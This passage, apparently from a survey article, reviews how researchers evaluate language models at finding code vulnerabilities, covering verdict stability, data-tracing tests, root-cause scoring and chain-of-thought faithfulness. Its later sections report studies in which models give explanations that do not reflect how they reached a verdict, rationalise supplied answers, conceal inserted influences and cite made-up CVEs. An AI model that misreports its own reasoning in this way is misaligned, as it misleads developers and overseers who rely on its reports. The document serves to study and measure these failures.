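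Access to tools probably explains much of this difference. An agent that can run a program can find out that its idea is wrong and keep trying, while one that can only read the code has to trust its analysis. Running the program can also make reading unnecessary. Three of Honarvar and colleagues' puzzles revealed the secret when an agent ran the supplied script, and nearly all the models solved them however garbled the code was. Solving those three therefore doesn't show whether a model understood the program.

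The effect was even smaller when agents repaired ordinary bugs from a written description. Mahmud and colleagues tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.5, on 54 such tasks. Success rates fell by at most 6.7 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant in only six of 16 combinations of model, agent software and test set. They chose their edits at random, and edits chosen to make the agents fail could have larger effects.

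### Why a steady verdict isn't enough

A model that flags every function never changes its verdict when someone renames a variable. It passes this test perfectly without analysing anything.

The null model from the previous section shows how much stability a high flag rate can produce. Its chance of giving the original and the edited version the same verdict is:

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

A model that flagged each version of a function at random with probability *p* would give the same verdict before and after an edit with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This is 50% at *p* = 0.5, 79% at 0.88 (the rate at which GPT-5.2 flagged functions in Cichoń and Dmitruk's test), and 100% at 1. A report that a model kept its verdict on 79% of edited functions therefore means little without the model's flag rate.

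Using their simplest prompt, Ullah and colleagues tested CodeLlama 34B ten times on each of two vulnerable functions and their fixed versions. The model flagged all four as vulnerable every time. With the same prompt, they also tried seven trivial edits on each of 12 pieces of code. None of the 84 edited versions turned a correct answer into a wrong one, even though the model couldn't tell the two fixed functions from the vulnerable ones.

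*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 was over 99% accurate on disguised vulnerable code when the prompt named the vulnerability to look for. A high score on vulnerable samples alone doesn't show that a model can tell vulnerable code from safe code, because a model that always answered yes would score 100%.

A stable verdict is informative only if the model also changes its verdict when the facts change. The table below shows how five imaginary models would judge the two badge functions and a renamed copy of each, assuming the visitor's name comes from a web form.

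| What the model reacts to | Unchecked | Unchecked, renamed | Checked | Checked, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a long name can reach the copy | flags | flags | clears | clears |
| Nothing, it flags all code | flags | flags | flags | flags |
| The word `strcpy` | flags | flags | flags | flags |
| A variable called `label` | flags | clears | flags | clears |
| The absence of `strlen` | flags | flags | clears | clears |

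Renaming exposes only the model that reacts to `label`. It misses the one that reacts to `strcpy`, because `strcpy` is a library function and keeps its name. Adding the fix exposes that model and the one that flags everything. The model that looks for `strlen` passes both tests, and only code with a broken check, like the one with `>` in the first section, would expose it.

### People struggle with odd-looking code too

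Soloway and Ehrlich's findings were one reason not to treat a drop in performance as proof that a model can't reason, and a newer experiment provides another. In *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) asked people to predict the output of short Python and JavaScript functions. Some versions had new or misleading names, some had rearranged control flow, and some had both. People generally took longer on the altered code and tended to make more mistakes, although heavier alteration didn't always make the task harder.

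*On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) tests models on code with confusing or meaningless names. Because misleading names can fool programmers too, the paper doesn't claim that models and people understand code in fundamentally different ways.

How a reader responds to losing the familiar cues may be more informative than the drop in performance. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, response times suggest that people switched from quick guesses to slower, more deliberate reasoning. The agents studied by Honarvar and colleagues also did more work on the altered puzzles and often ran out of tokens before finishing.

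GPT-5.6 Sol behaved differently in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. Its failed attempts on edited projects averaged 7,091 output tokens, against 8,685 for its successes on the originals, so it often stopped early with a wrong answer. That comparison covers only six projects and six successful attempts, and the agent had no way to test its answer before submitting it. The people in Nguyen and colleagues' study were predicting outputs rather than looking for vulnerabilities, so we can't infer from their results how many of the same flaws a human expert would have missed.

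## Asking models to trace data and predict the effect of changes

Tests with patched pairs and rewritten code measure reasoning indirectly, by checking whether a model's verdict changes when it should. Some researchers instead ask models about the facts that a sound verdict depends on. For the checked badge function in the first section, they might ask whether changing `name` can affect the `strcpy` call, whether that call runs when the name has 40 letters, or what would happen if someone deleted the length check.

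The answer to a tracing question is harder to guess than a verdict on whether code is vulnerable. A coin toss gives the right verdict half the time, but a guess almost never gives the exact contents of several variables partway through a program. Tracing is only part of vulnerability reasoning, though. A model must also know which operations are dangerous and base its verdict on what it traced.

### A list that looks like an injection flaw

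Fort's April 2026 article, the source of the FreeBSD test, also includes a tracing problem. It is a short Java program from the OWASP Benchmark, the public collection that Johnson and colleagues used. The program takes text from a web request and builds a database query. If the user's text goes into the query unchecked, an attacker can add database commands of their own, which is called SQL injection. With shortened names, the lines that matter are:

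```java
list.add("safe");
list.add(param);
list.add("moresafe");
list.remove(0);
bar = list.get(1);
```

Here `param` is the user's input, and the program later puts `bar` into the query. Java numbers the items in a list from 0, so the list changes like this:

| After this line | Item 0 | Item 1 | Item 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `add("safe")` | "safe" | – | – |
| `add(param)` | "safe" | user's input | – |
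| `add("moresafe")` | "safe" | user's input | "moresafe" |
| `remove(0)` | user's input | "moresafe" | – |

The last line reads item 1, which is now the fixed text "moresafe", so the user's input never reaches the database. An expert who saw a web request and a query built from pieces of text would suspect an injection flaw, but following these five lines rules it out.

Fort's detailed results cover 33 models:

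| Result | Models |
|---|---|
| Right in every trial | Claude Opus 4.6, o3, GPT-OSS-20b, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 |
| Right in some trials | Qwen3 32B (3 of 4), o4-mini (1 of 3) |
| Partly right or borderline | Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Unclear | GPT-5.4 Pro |
| Wrong | 20 others, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-OSS-120b and Gemini 2.5 Flash |

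The models that got it wrong made different mistakes. Claude 3 Haiku called the code a "classic SQL injection", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never traced the data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 traced the list but gave item 1 as the user's input, which was true only before the removal. GPT-OSS-120b worked through the list but still called the flaw critical.

Fort gives a single grade for the trace and the verdict, which makes some results hard to classify. The main text lists every Anthropic model up to Opus 4.5 as failing, but the detailed results show Opus 4.5 with a full trace and a borderline pass.

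Fort describes the pattern as close to "inverse scaling", with small, cheap models beating large ones. This claim again suits AISLE's commercial interests, and the evidence for it is weak because it comes from a single program, many of the models were tested only once, and several small models also failed, including GPT-4.1 Nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Whether a model works through the problem before answering may matter more than its size. Four of the six models that were always right (o3, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-20b) are built to do that.

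The program is also tiny and public, and Fort considers it almost certain that large models saw it in training. Memorization could explain some of the right answers, though not the wrong ones. Fort reports no results for a version in which the input does reach the query, so a model that called all code safe would have passed. Fort first ran the test in May 2025, so the failures are weak evidence about the leading models of December 2026.

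### SV-TrustEval-C

Li and colleagues asked similar questions on a much larger scale. They started with 377 C files from Juliet that together cover 82 CWE classes, each containing a safe and an unsafe function. They removed the telltale names and comments, then used a program to generate 2,583 variants with extra branches and conditions. From these they made 9,401 multiple-choice questions of five types. The table gives the number of questions of each type and the accuracy of three of the eleven models without worked examples.

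| Type | What the model had to decide | Questions | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | CodeQwen 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data flow | Whether changing one element affects a given function call | 2,430 | 60.6% | 63.2% | 35.8% |
| Control flow | Whether a condition or loop affects a given function call | 1,345 | 65.2% | 74.0% | 34.9% |
| Counterfactual | Whether altered code is safe, unsafe, or safe but no longer does its job | 3,748 | 41.6% | 45.2% | 33.1% |
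| Repair | Which condition removes the flaw and keeps the code working | 1,159 | 31.2% | 2.7% | 33.7% |
| Prediction | Which variant triggers a named weakness | 719 | 19.6% | 28.9% | 26.7% |

Li and colleagues group the last three types as "semantic reasoning". No model averaged above 32% on them without examples. Each question had three substantive answers, so guessing among those would score about 33%.

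The highest semantic average, 31.2%, belonged to CodeQwen 1.5, a small model that had called all 377 safe functions vulnerable. To expose cases like this, Li and colleagues calculated a *consistency score*, which counts an answer only if the model also judged the original code correctly:

consistency = questions with both the answer and the original verdict right / all questions

The consistency score required a model to be right about both the safe and the unsafe original for most question types, but only the safe one for repair questions. CodeQwen was never right about the safe original, so it got a consistency score of zero on repair questions despite scoring 33.7% on them. Consistency on the semantic questions averaged below 50% across the models.

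Li and colleagues take the low scores as evidence that the models rely on patterns. This is convincing for CodeQwen but less so for other models, because the formula can give a low score both to a model that traces data poorly and to one that traces it well but misjudges the original code. Llama 3.1 405B recognised only 24% of the safe originals, which limits its consistency score however well it answers everything else.

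A model can answer tracing questions without tracing anything by assuming that everything in a program affects everything else, just as it can flag every function as vulnerable. CodeQwen, CodeLlama and CodeGemma did this. They were right less than 30% of the time when two elements had no connection, but improved on the longest chains, where "connected" was always correct. On control flow, GPT-4 Turbo instead tended to miss indirect effects. It was right on 81% of questions when a condition affected the call directly, 16% when the effect passed through one intermediate step and 6% when it passed through two.

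Many models also answered "unsafe" when the generator had put the vulnerable code on a path that never runs. This is stronger evidence of pattern matching than a low average score, because the dangerous code was visible and only the control flow made it harmless.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Li and colleagues left out OpenAI's o1, the reasoning model of the time, because of its cost. They also limited each answer to 50 tokens, because they needed only the letter of the chosen option, so the models had to trace chains of several steps with almost no room to write them out. The format also affected the scores in other ways. Llama scored 2.7% on repairs largely because it chose "unknown". Worked examples raised its score to 29.1% but cut GPT-4 Turbo's from 31.2% to 1.5%.

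### Newer models and longer programs

Most of the newer tracing tests use ordinary programs, not vulnerable ones. In CRUXEval, a common starting point, a model has to predict the outputs of 800 Python functions, each 3 to 13 lines long, from their inputs. *CWM* (2025) reports that Meta's Code World Model, which was trained partly on records of running programs, got 94% of these right when it could reason first and 88% when it instead wrote out the program's state line by line. Tests on functions this short no longer show which strong models are better.

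*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (October 2026) has a harder version of this test. It uses 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly from programming contests, and gives the model no tools. In each of 400 cases, the model predicts a program's output for two inputs, one that leads to a short run and one that leads to a longer run. It also predicts the values of selected variables at two points in the longer run, one inside a loop and one just after it. In one case, the short run goes through the loop five times and the longer run 1,002 times.

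| Model | Reasoning setting | Output, short run | Output, long run | Variables inside the loop | Variables after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | high | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | high | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | high | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | high | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | minimal | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
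| DeepSeek V4 Pro | off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | off | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With reasoning turned off, DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 92% to 19% on the short runs. A model that traces programs well may barely be able to do so without room to write out its reasoning. The 50-token limit in SV-TrustEval-C therefore probably hid some of the models' ability, though nobody has rerun those questions with newer models and no limit.

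Even the best model made many mistakes on longer runs. On one routine from NetworkX, a widely used Python library, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning answered 6 of 120 questions correctly, and the other settings answered none correctly. Length may not be the only cause, because a longer input also changes which branches a program takes and how large its numbers are.

It's unclear how much this matters for finding vulnerabilities. A human expert would run the program rather than trace 1,002 rounds of a loop by hand, or would work out something that holds in every round, such as that an index never exceeds the length of a buffer. Failing to predict an exact value after 1,002 rounds is therefore much weaker evidence against a model than mistracing the five-line list.

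Finding a vulnerability often means working backwards from a dangerous operation to an input that would reach it. In *The Path Not Taken*, Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 models could reason both forwards and backwards about 445 Python programs. Each model had to list exactly which lines run for a given input, then change the input so that the program took a branch it had skipped. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, did both on its first try for 87.6% of the simplest programs but only 55.3% of the most complicated.

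Many of the other models could do one half but not the other. On the most complicated programs, Llama 3.3 70B found a suitable input 51% of the time but never listed the lines correctly. Hasanov and colleagues suggest that such a model changes inputs by rule of thumb, without following the program. This is possible, but the lists were also graded more strictly. One wrong line made a whole list incorrect, while any input that reached the branch was accepted. With partial credit for the lists, the larger open models came close to GPT-5 Mini, so many of the failed lists were probably almost right.

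Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes had the reverse problem, listing the lines correctly but proposing an input that didn't work. In some cases this was because it had confused two Python functions for splitting text, `split()` and `splitlines()`. A bug hunter who made this kind of mistake would know which path leads to the flaw but send an input that doesn't reach it.

### Right verdict, wrong trace

When a model gives the right verdict but the wrong trace, the verdict probably rested on something other than the trace. For example, in its report on the `strncpy` bug, Claude Sonnet 4.5 blamed `sprintf`. The problem seems to be common. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* found errors in models' reasoning about as often when the verdict was correct as when it was incorrect.

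However, a tracing error undermines a verdict only if correcting it would change the verdict or the reason for it. In Fort's FreeBSD test, most of the models calculated that 96 bytes were left in the buffer, while DeepSeek R1 calculated 88, which matches the published memory layout. Both figures lead to the same conclusion, because the sender could supply far more bytes than either.

How the evaluator asked for the trace also matters. In *CoRE*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 60 programming problems, each solved by several different programs. They asked separately for the final outputs and for intermediate values. When prompted for a direct answer, GPT-5 predicted every output correctly for 84.6% of the problems but got only 19.0% of the intermediate values right. Gao and colleagues call this "superficial execution", meaning that a model reaches the right output without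 following the steps.

Their other results make that interpretation doubtful. GPT-5's score on intermediate values rose from 19.0% to 64.9% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Claude 4.5 got 62.4% even with the direct prompt, although it was worse than GPT-5 at predicting outputs. GPT-5's low score therefore probably reflects how it responded to the direct prompt more than how it executes code.

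With step-by-step prompts, seven of the eight models, including Claude 3.7 and o3, scored between 63% and 68% on intermediate values. Models of such different strength would not normally score so close together. One possible reason is that some questions are ambiguous or have a wrong answer key. Five of the eight models wrote the questions, although human experts checked them. If some questions are flawed, the remaining gap between outputs and intermediate values is weaker evidence of superficial execution than it appears to be.

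### Right trace, wrong verdict

GPT-OSS-120b's answer to the list problem shows the opposite mismatch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also traced the list correctly but opened its answer by saying the code had a critical injection flaw. In cases like these, the model has the deciding fact but doesn't use it or gives it too little weight. This resembles Cichoń and Dmitruk's finding that models' internal activations contain information their verdicts don't reflect.

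The model may also be applying a different standard, using "vulnerable" to mean that someone should fix the code. That is good advice even if the label is wrong, because the list code is safe only by accident and a small edit could let the user's input through. Fort's ideal answer, from o3, makes both points. An evaluator who records only the label can't distinguish a model that traced the list and then gave this warning from one that didn't understand the trace.

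A larger experiment removes most of the tracing from the task. *AutoTrace* (Zibaeirad, Vieira and Zimmermann, 2026) presents a system that follows a vulnerability from the attacker's input to the dangerous operation, even across several functions, and uses it to make 771 pairs of vulnerable and patched code. For each version, a model received the class of weakness, the important variable and the code along the path, and had to decide whether that version was vulnerable.

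One pair comes from FreeType, a library for displaying fonts. The dangerous operation reads from a buffer, and the fix adds a bounds check in a different file, three function calls earlier. The line that reads the buffer is identical in both versions, so a model has to notice the check and work out that it limits the value that later reaches that line.

The results for the seven models include their net scores, calculated as in the section on patched pairs:

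| Model | Vulnerable versions flagged | Fixed versions flagged | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.5% | 69.5% | 18.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 60.3% | 45.3% | 15.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 88.5% | 74.2% | 14.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 59.9% | 49.7% | 10.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 89.2% | 83.9% | 5.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.2% | 92.6% | 2.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 56.3% | 56.2% | 0.1 |

Zibaeirad and colleagues single out MiniMax M2.7, which had reasoning turned on, because it was the best at recognizing fixed code as safe. But it missed many more vulnerabilities than Gemini 3 Flash and had a slightly lower net score. Its results were more even mainly because it flagged less code.

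Missing context probably doesn't explain the low scores, since human annotators settled on a label for every sample, 92% of them without discussion. The models received the path but never had to explain it, so the experiment doesn't show whether they understood it and then ignored it or never followed it at all. The seven models don't include the leading ones of December 2026.

Agents that call code vulnerable are more likely to be right when they show how an attacker's input could reach it. *Taxi* (November 2026) examined 1,546 cases in which agents had called flagged code vulnerable, and used another model to sort them by whether the agent had shown such a path or had only pointed to a risky pattern. The verdicts with a path were right 18% of the time, compared with 9% for the rest.

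So more than four in five of these verdicts were wrong, even with a path. The sorting model looked for a path without checking that it was real, so some of the paths may not have existed. But a real path doesn't establish a vulnerability either. For example, the checked badge function is safe although `name` still has a path to `strcpy`.

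## Checking the stated reason for a verdict

Models usually give a reason for their verdicts, and an evaluator can compare that reason with the flaw the developers fixed. If the reason is wrong, a correct verdict probably came from luck or habit. A correct reason is harder to interpret, because a model can reach a verdict in one way and justify it in another.

### Scoring a reason against the known flaw

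Lu and colleagues tested ten models on both the vulnerable and the fixed code for 114 CVEs from 26 CWE classes. The models also saw the surrounding context, such as the functions that call the vulnerable one, and had to return a verdict and a short statement of the root cause.

Grading those statements required a reference answer for each CVE. GPT-5 drafted these answers from the CVE descriptions, the fixes and the developers' discussions. For 100 of the CVEs, two researchers worked out the root cause without seeing GPT-5's draft, and their answers always matched it. For the other 14, the evidence conflicted, so people decided the answer.

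GPT-5 also judged the explanations. It accepted any wording that gave the same cause as the reference, and rejected explanations that gave a different cause, named the wrong variable or function, or were generic. For the unchecked badge function, "nothing limits the length of the name before `strcpy` copies it" would pass, and "the function handles text unsafely" would fail. Claude Sonnet 4.5's report from the first section also fails, because it places the flaw in `sprintf` instead of the `strncpy` call. That vulnerability counts as missed in the score, although the verdict was correct.

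The rules are more lenient for fixed code:

| Code | Verdict | Stated reason | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | vulnerable | Matches the root cause | Correct |
| Vulnerable | vulnerable | Gives another cause | Missed vulnerability |
| Vulnerable | safe | Not considered | Missed vulnerability |
| Fixed | safe | Not considered | Correct |
| Fixed | vulnerable | Judge finds a mismatch | False alarm |
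| Fixed | vulnerable | Recognises the fix, or raises a different concern | Correct |

The last row exists because fixed code can contain other flaws, but it also means that a model could invent a new problem in the fixed code and still get credit. This can't have happened often, because the published totals imply that the judge accepted the reason for at most 45 wrong verdicts out of 2,166.

To check GPT-5's performance as the judge, two researchers read 400 of the 4,560 explanations. GPT-5 had been wrong on 9% of those it rejected and 1.5% of those it accepted. If the same error rates held for all correct verdicts, the share with a wrong reason would fall from the reported 30.3% to about 29%, so these mistakes barely affect the result.

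### How often the reason is wrong

The 30.3% figure combines results from two prompts. With the basic prompt, 34.6% of correct verdicts came with a wrong reason. When the prompt named the class of weakness, the share fell to 26.1%.

These figures are less surprising given that only 52.5% of all the verdicts were correct, when guessing would have got 50%. A model that guesses will often get the verdict right but rarely name the right cause. The 2,394 correct verdicts also include fixed functions that the models rightly called safe, so 30.3% isn't the error rate for vulnerabilities that a model found.

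Every model explained both versions correctly in fewer than 30% of the pairs. That percentage is a share of all pairs, including those in which the model never found the flaw, so it doesn't support Lu and colleagues' conclusion that a model which identifies a vulnerability fails to understand the fix more than 70% of the time. For example, a model that explained half of the vulnerable functions correctly, and both versions in 29% of the pairs, would have failed on the fix in only 42% of the cases where it had found the flaw.

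In *DREA*, Sun and Meng (2026) give a cleaner figure because they scored reasons only for vulnerable functions that a model had flagged. Their test has 100 Python vulnerabilities and their fixes. Each model judged each function in isolation, then again in an agent system where a smaller model searched the repository on the larger model's behalf.

| Model | What it could see | Vulnerable functions flagged, of 100 | Flagged for the right reason | Share with a wrong reason |
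|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Function only | 39 | 23 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Repository | 80 | 36 | 55% |
| GLM-4.7 | Function only | 54 | 29 | 46% |
| GLM-4.7 | Repository | 59 | 32 | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | Function only | 42 | 31 | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | Repository | 53 | 36 | 32% |

Searching the repository doubled the number of vulnerable functions that DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged but added only 13 correct explanations. Sun and Meng suggest that the extra cases were harder to explain. The model may also have become more likely to flag any code, since it flagged 45 of the fixed functions with the repository and 32 without it.

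When the models gave wrong reasons, they often cited "insufficient input validation", whatever the flaw was. This looks like pattern matching, because that phrase fits a large share of all vulnerabilities. The phrase misses the flaw in one of the CVEs, where a function for publishing drafts checks that the user has permission to publish, but not that the permission covers the particular draft. Because the function appears to have the check it needs, a reader has to compare it with similar functions elsewhere to see what is missing.

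The judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with one security researcher on 96% of 50 sampled cases and with another on 94%. It marked a reason as wrong if it described a plausible vulnerability other than the documented one, so some of the "wrong" reasons may describe real flaws.

*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* includes a manual audit of newer models. Two security experts read explanations by GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemma 4 26B for 64 pairs of functions. The vulnerable version in each pair had a use-after-free flaw, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. The models gave the right verdict 46% to 60% of the time, but named the correct type of flaw for only 3% to 16% of the vulnerable functions.

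The paper's abstract also states that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims. The detailed results support that figure for at most one model, Sonnet 5. It cited outside knowledge, such as a known CVE, in 44% of its answers, and 61% of those citations were wrong. The other three models almost never cited outside knowledge. Across the four models, 19% to 34% of answers relied on unverifiable claims about code the model hadn't seen.

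Unlike studies that found poor explanations, *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) reports high ratings for some models. Human raters scored the correctness and comprehensiveness of explanations from 0 to 2, and gave Claude Haiku 4.5 an average of 1.94 and GPT-4.1 Mini 1.84. Models that detected vulnerabilities less well also made more mistakes in their explanations. This scoring may be more forgiving than requiring an explanation to match one documented cause.

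### What goes wrong in the explanations

Lu and colleagues sorted the errors they found by hand into 12 types in four groups. The examples in the last column are invented and use the badge functions.

| Group | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | Looking at the wrong part of the code | Discussing only `send_to_printer` |
| Understanding the code | Misreading data flow, control flow, the logic inside a function, or the interaction between functions | Stating that the copy still runs after the length check has failed |
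| Logic | Ignoring contrary evidence, mistaking a surface feature for the cause, starting from a false assumption, or contradicting oneself | Calling the checked version vulnerable without mentioning the check |
| Invention and padding | Making up code, building far-fetched attacks, or repeating stock advice | Describing a variable that isn't there |

Every model's most common errors were in understanding the code and in logic. Models ignored contrary evidence especially often, with 109 cases for DeepSeek-V3 alone. They made things up less often, and this was often rarer still in stronger models. Errors also tended to occur together, as when a model misread a condition and then based its argument on the misreading.

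These counts are rougher than the root-cause scores. GPT-5 assigned the types for all 2,846 rejected explanations, and its agreement with the human labels was substantial but not near-perfect (a kappa of 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

It is also unclear how much the models misread code. In a preliminary experiment for *Trusting the Tool*, a DeepSeek model made 337 checkable claims about the structure of short Python programs, and none was wrong. The researchers also read its answers on 30 PrimeVul pairs and found that its statements about individual lines were almost always correct. Its mistakes were leaving things out and misjudging what mattered. This fits the larger study's finding that models often ignored evidence, but not its finding of many comprehension errors. That study included much weaker models, which may explain part of the difference.

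### Grading without a reference answer

The judges above could compare each explanation with a known root cause. Outside a test, the root cause usually isn't known, so a judge has to find the errors in an explanation without a reference.

*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* presents VERA, a system for auditing explanations in that situation. The model must fill in a form listing the variables it considered, each operation on them, the path on which that operation runs, and the resulting memory state. VERA then checks, mostly with fixed rules, whether the entries match the code and each other. In one record, a variable became empty and the program used it in the next step, but the model marked the code as free of that kind of error. VERA caught the contradiction, while a language model acting as judge found no error and praised the analysis.

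The main experiment used six models, including Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8 27B. Of their records, 39% contained a mistake about how the memory changed state, whether the verdict was right or wrong. In 32% of pairs, a model's records failed exactly the same checks on the vulnerable and fixed versions, which suggests that the errors came from features the versions shared.

Language models judging free-form explanations missed 87% of the cases in which VERA found an error. That comparison probably exaggerates their weakness, because VERA examined the forms while the judges read separate free-form answers, and some mistakes may have arisen only when a model had to fill in the form. Two prompts for the same judge also led to different conclusions on more than half of the explanations.

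A cheaper method is to measure how similar an explanation is to a reference text. Safdar, Mateen and colleagues (2025), in *QuiLL*, combine the correctness of the verdict with *cosine similarity*. A program turns each text into a list of numbers, *a* and *b*, and calculates:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction, which tends to happen when the texts cover the same subject. But "`sprintf` writes past the buffer" and "`strncpy` reads past the buffer" describe different bugs, even though they cover nearly the same subject. Claude Sonnet 4.5's mistaken report could therefore get a high similarity score.

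### Whether the reason led to the verdict

Even a perfect root-cause score only shows that an explanation matches the code, not that it matches what happened inside the model. An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes the process that produced the answer. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, the stated steps must affect the answer, the conclusion must depend on them, and the explanation must include every important factor and correctly describe how those factors combined.

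Researchers began testing this in earnest in 2023. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Turpin and colleagues found that models influenced by a biased prompt could justify their answers without mentioning the bias. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that the model's answer depended heavily on the reasoning in some tasks and hardly at all in others.

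More recently, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that reasoning models often settle on an answer in a single step, well before they stop writing, and that the remaining steps leave it unchanged. Stopping the models at that point shortened their reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy.

When a model reaches its answer depends on the task. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a probe could read the answer to easier questions from a model's internals near the start, before the text revealed it. By contrast, in *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), two small Qwen models were tested on school maths problems, and on those they eventually got right, they had the answer after the first step less than 5% of the time. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to do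 the task.

None of these experiments used vulnerabilities, but they suggest that difficulty matters for vulnerabilities too. A model may recognise an unchecked `strcpy` immediately and write its analysis afterwards. It is less likely to be able to trace a value through several functions before writing the analysis. The tracing tests in the previous section support this, since models did far worse on them without written reasoning.

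Models can also build an argument for an answer supplied to them. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) cites a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku's internals in which the model made up plausible reasoning to support an answer it had received. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that when researchers alter a model's activations to push it toward a wrong answer, the model either states false premises that support the answer or states true premises and draws a conclusion that doesn't follow. Both patterns also occur in vulnerability reports. In Fort's FreeBSD test, for example, models defended their verdict on the fixed code by claiming that an unsigned length could be negative.

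An explanation can be unfaithful even if the reasoning before it affected the answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers steered models away from particular answers by inserting text into their reasoning, then asked the models to explain the result. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the inserted reason in 35.3% of cases when the reason was plausible and 5.1% when it was extreme. This matters for bug reports because a developer often sees only a summary that the model wrote after its reasoning. The root-cause statements that Lu and colleagues scored were also short summaries.

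The honesty of these explanations varies from case to case. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved logic puzzles with hints. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones.

A correct root cause is therefore weaker evidence of reasoning than it looks. A model that flags every `strcpy` can probably also reproduce the textbook explanation of a buffer overflow. For the unchecked badge function, it could correctly explain that an overlong name overflows the buffer, even though the length played no part in its verdict. The flaw would show only on the checked version, where the model's explanation would have to leave out the check or falsely claim that it can be bypassed.

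A model can also reach a sound verdict and explain it poorly. As the first section described, Claude 3.5 Haiku added two numbers correctly but gave an inaccurate account of its method. A model might similarly base its verdict on a missing check, then describe the problem in generic terms that a strict judge would reject. Cichoń and Dmitruk's probes detected information about fixes inside models that the models' verdicts didn't reflect, so explanations might leave some out too.

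### Trusting a note about the code

An evaluator can change something other than the code and see whether the verdict changes, rather than rely on the model's own explanation. *Trusting the Tool* did this by changing notes from a static analyser. The researchers ran 16,572 audits on 916 PrimeVul pairs, using eleven model configurations from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI.

The analyser lists risky operations in a function, the conditions that hold whenever each one runs, and anything the function doesn't guarantee. Models judged functions under six conditions:

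- no notes
- all the analyser's notes, which were true
- only true notes about operations that the fix affects
- only true notes about other operations
- a *false assurance*, which claims that the missing check exists in the vulnerable version
- a *false alarm*, which claims that the fixed version lacks the check that the fix added

A false assurance about the unchecked badge function might be that an earlier line limits the length of the name, and a false alarm about the checked version might be that nothing does. A model could refute either claim by reading the function.

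Showing all the true notes raised accuracy by about two points in the two configurations tested, which is within the margin of error. False notes had a larger effect, which depended on the claim in the note. The table compares false notes with true notes about the same operations for the first four configurations.

| Model | Vulnerable code flagged, true notes | Vulnerable code flagged, false assurance | Fixed code cleared, true notes | Fixed code cleared, false alarm |
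|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
| DeepSeek Flash, reasoning on | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning on | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
| Qwen Plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

False assurances made DeepSeek Chat miss more vulnerabilities, while false alarms made it judge more of the fixed functions safe. Each V4 Pro comparison covers fewer than 30 functions, so that model's 14-point drop could be due to chance.

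Accuracy can hide how much a model relies on the notes. If it already flags nearly everything, a false alarm can't push it much further. The researchers therefore measured how far each type of false note moved verdicts toward its own claim:

assurance shift = share called safe with false assurances − share called safe with true notes

alarm shift = share called vulnerable with false alarms − share called vulnerable with true notes

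asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

The assurance shift was calculated on vulnerable functions and the alarm shift on fixed ones. If a model followed both types of note equally, the asymmetry would be zero.

The researchers devised this measure after seeing the first results, so they fixed a hypothesis and an analysis script before testing seven more models. False assurances moved those models' verdicts 11 points toward "safe", and false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable". The average asymmetry was 16 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 10 to 24. Under false assurances, the share of vulnerable functions found fell most for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, by 19 points each. No false alarm significantly lowered accuracy in any of the eleven configurations.

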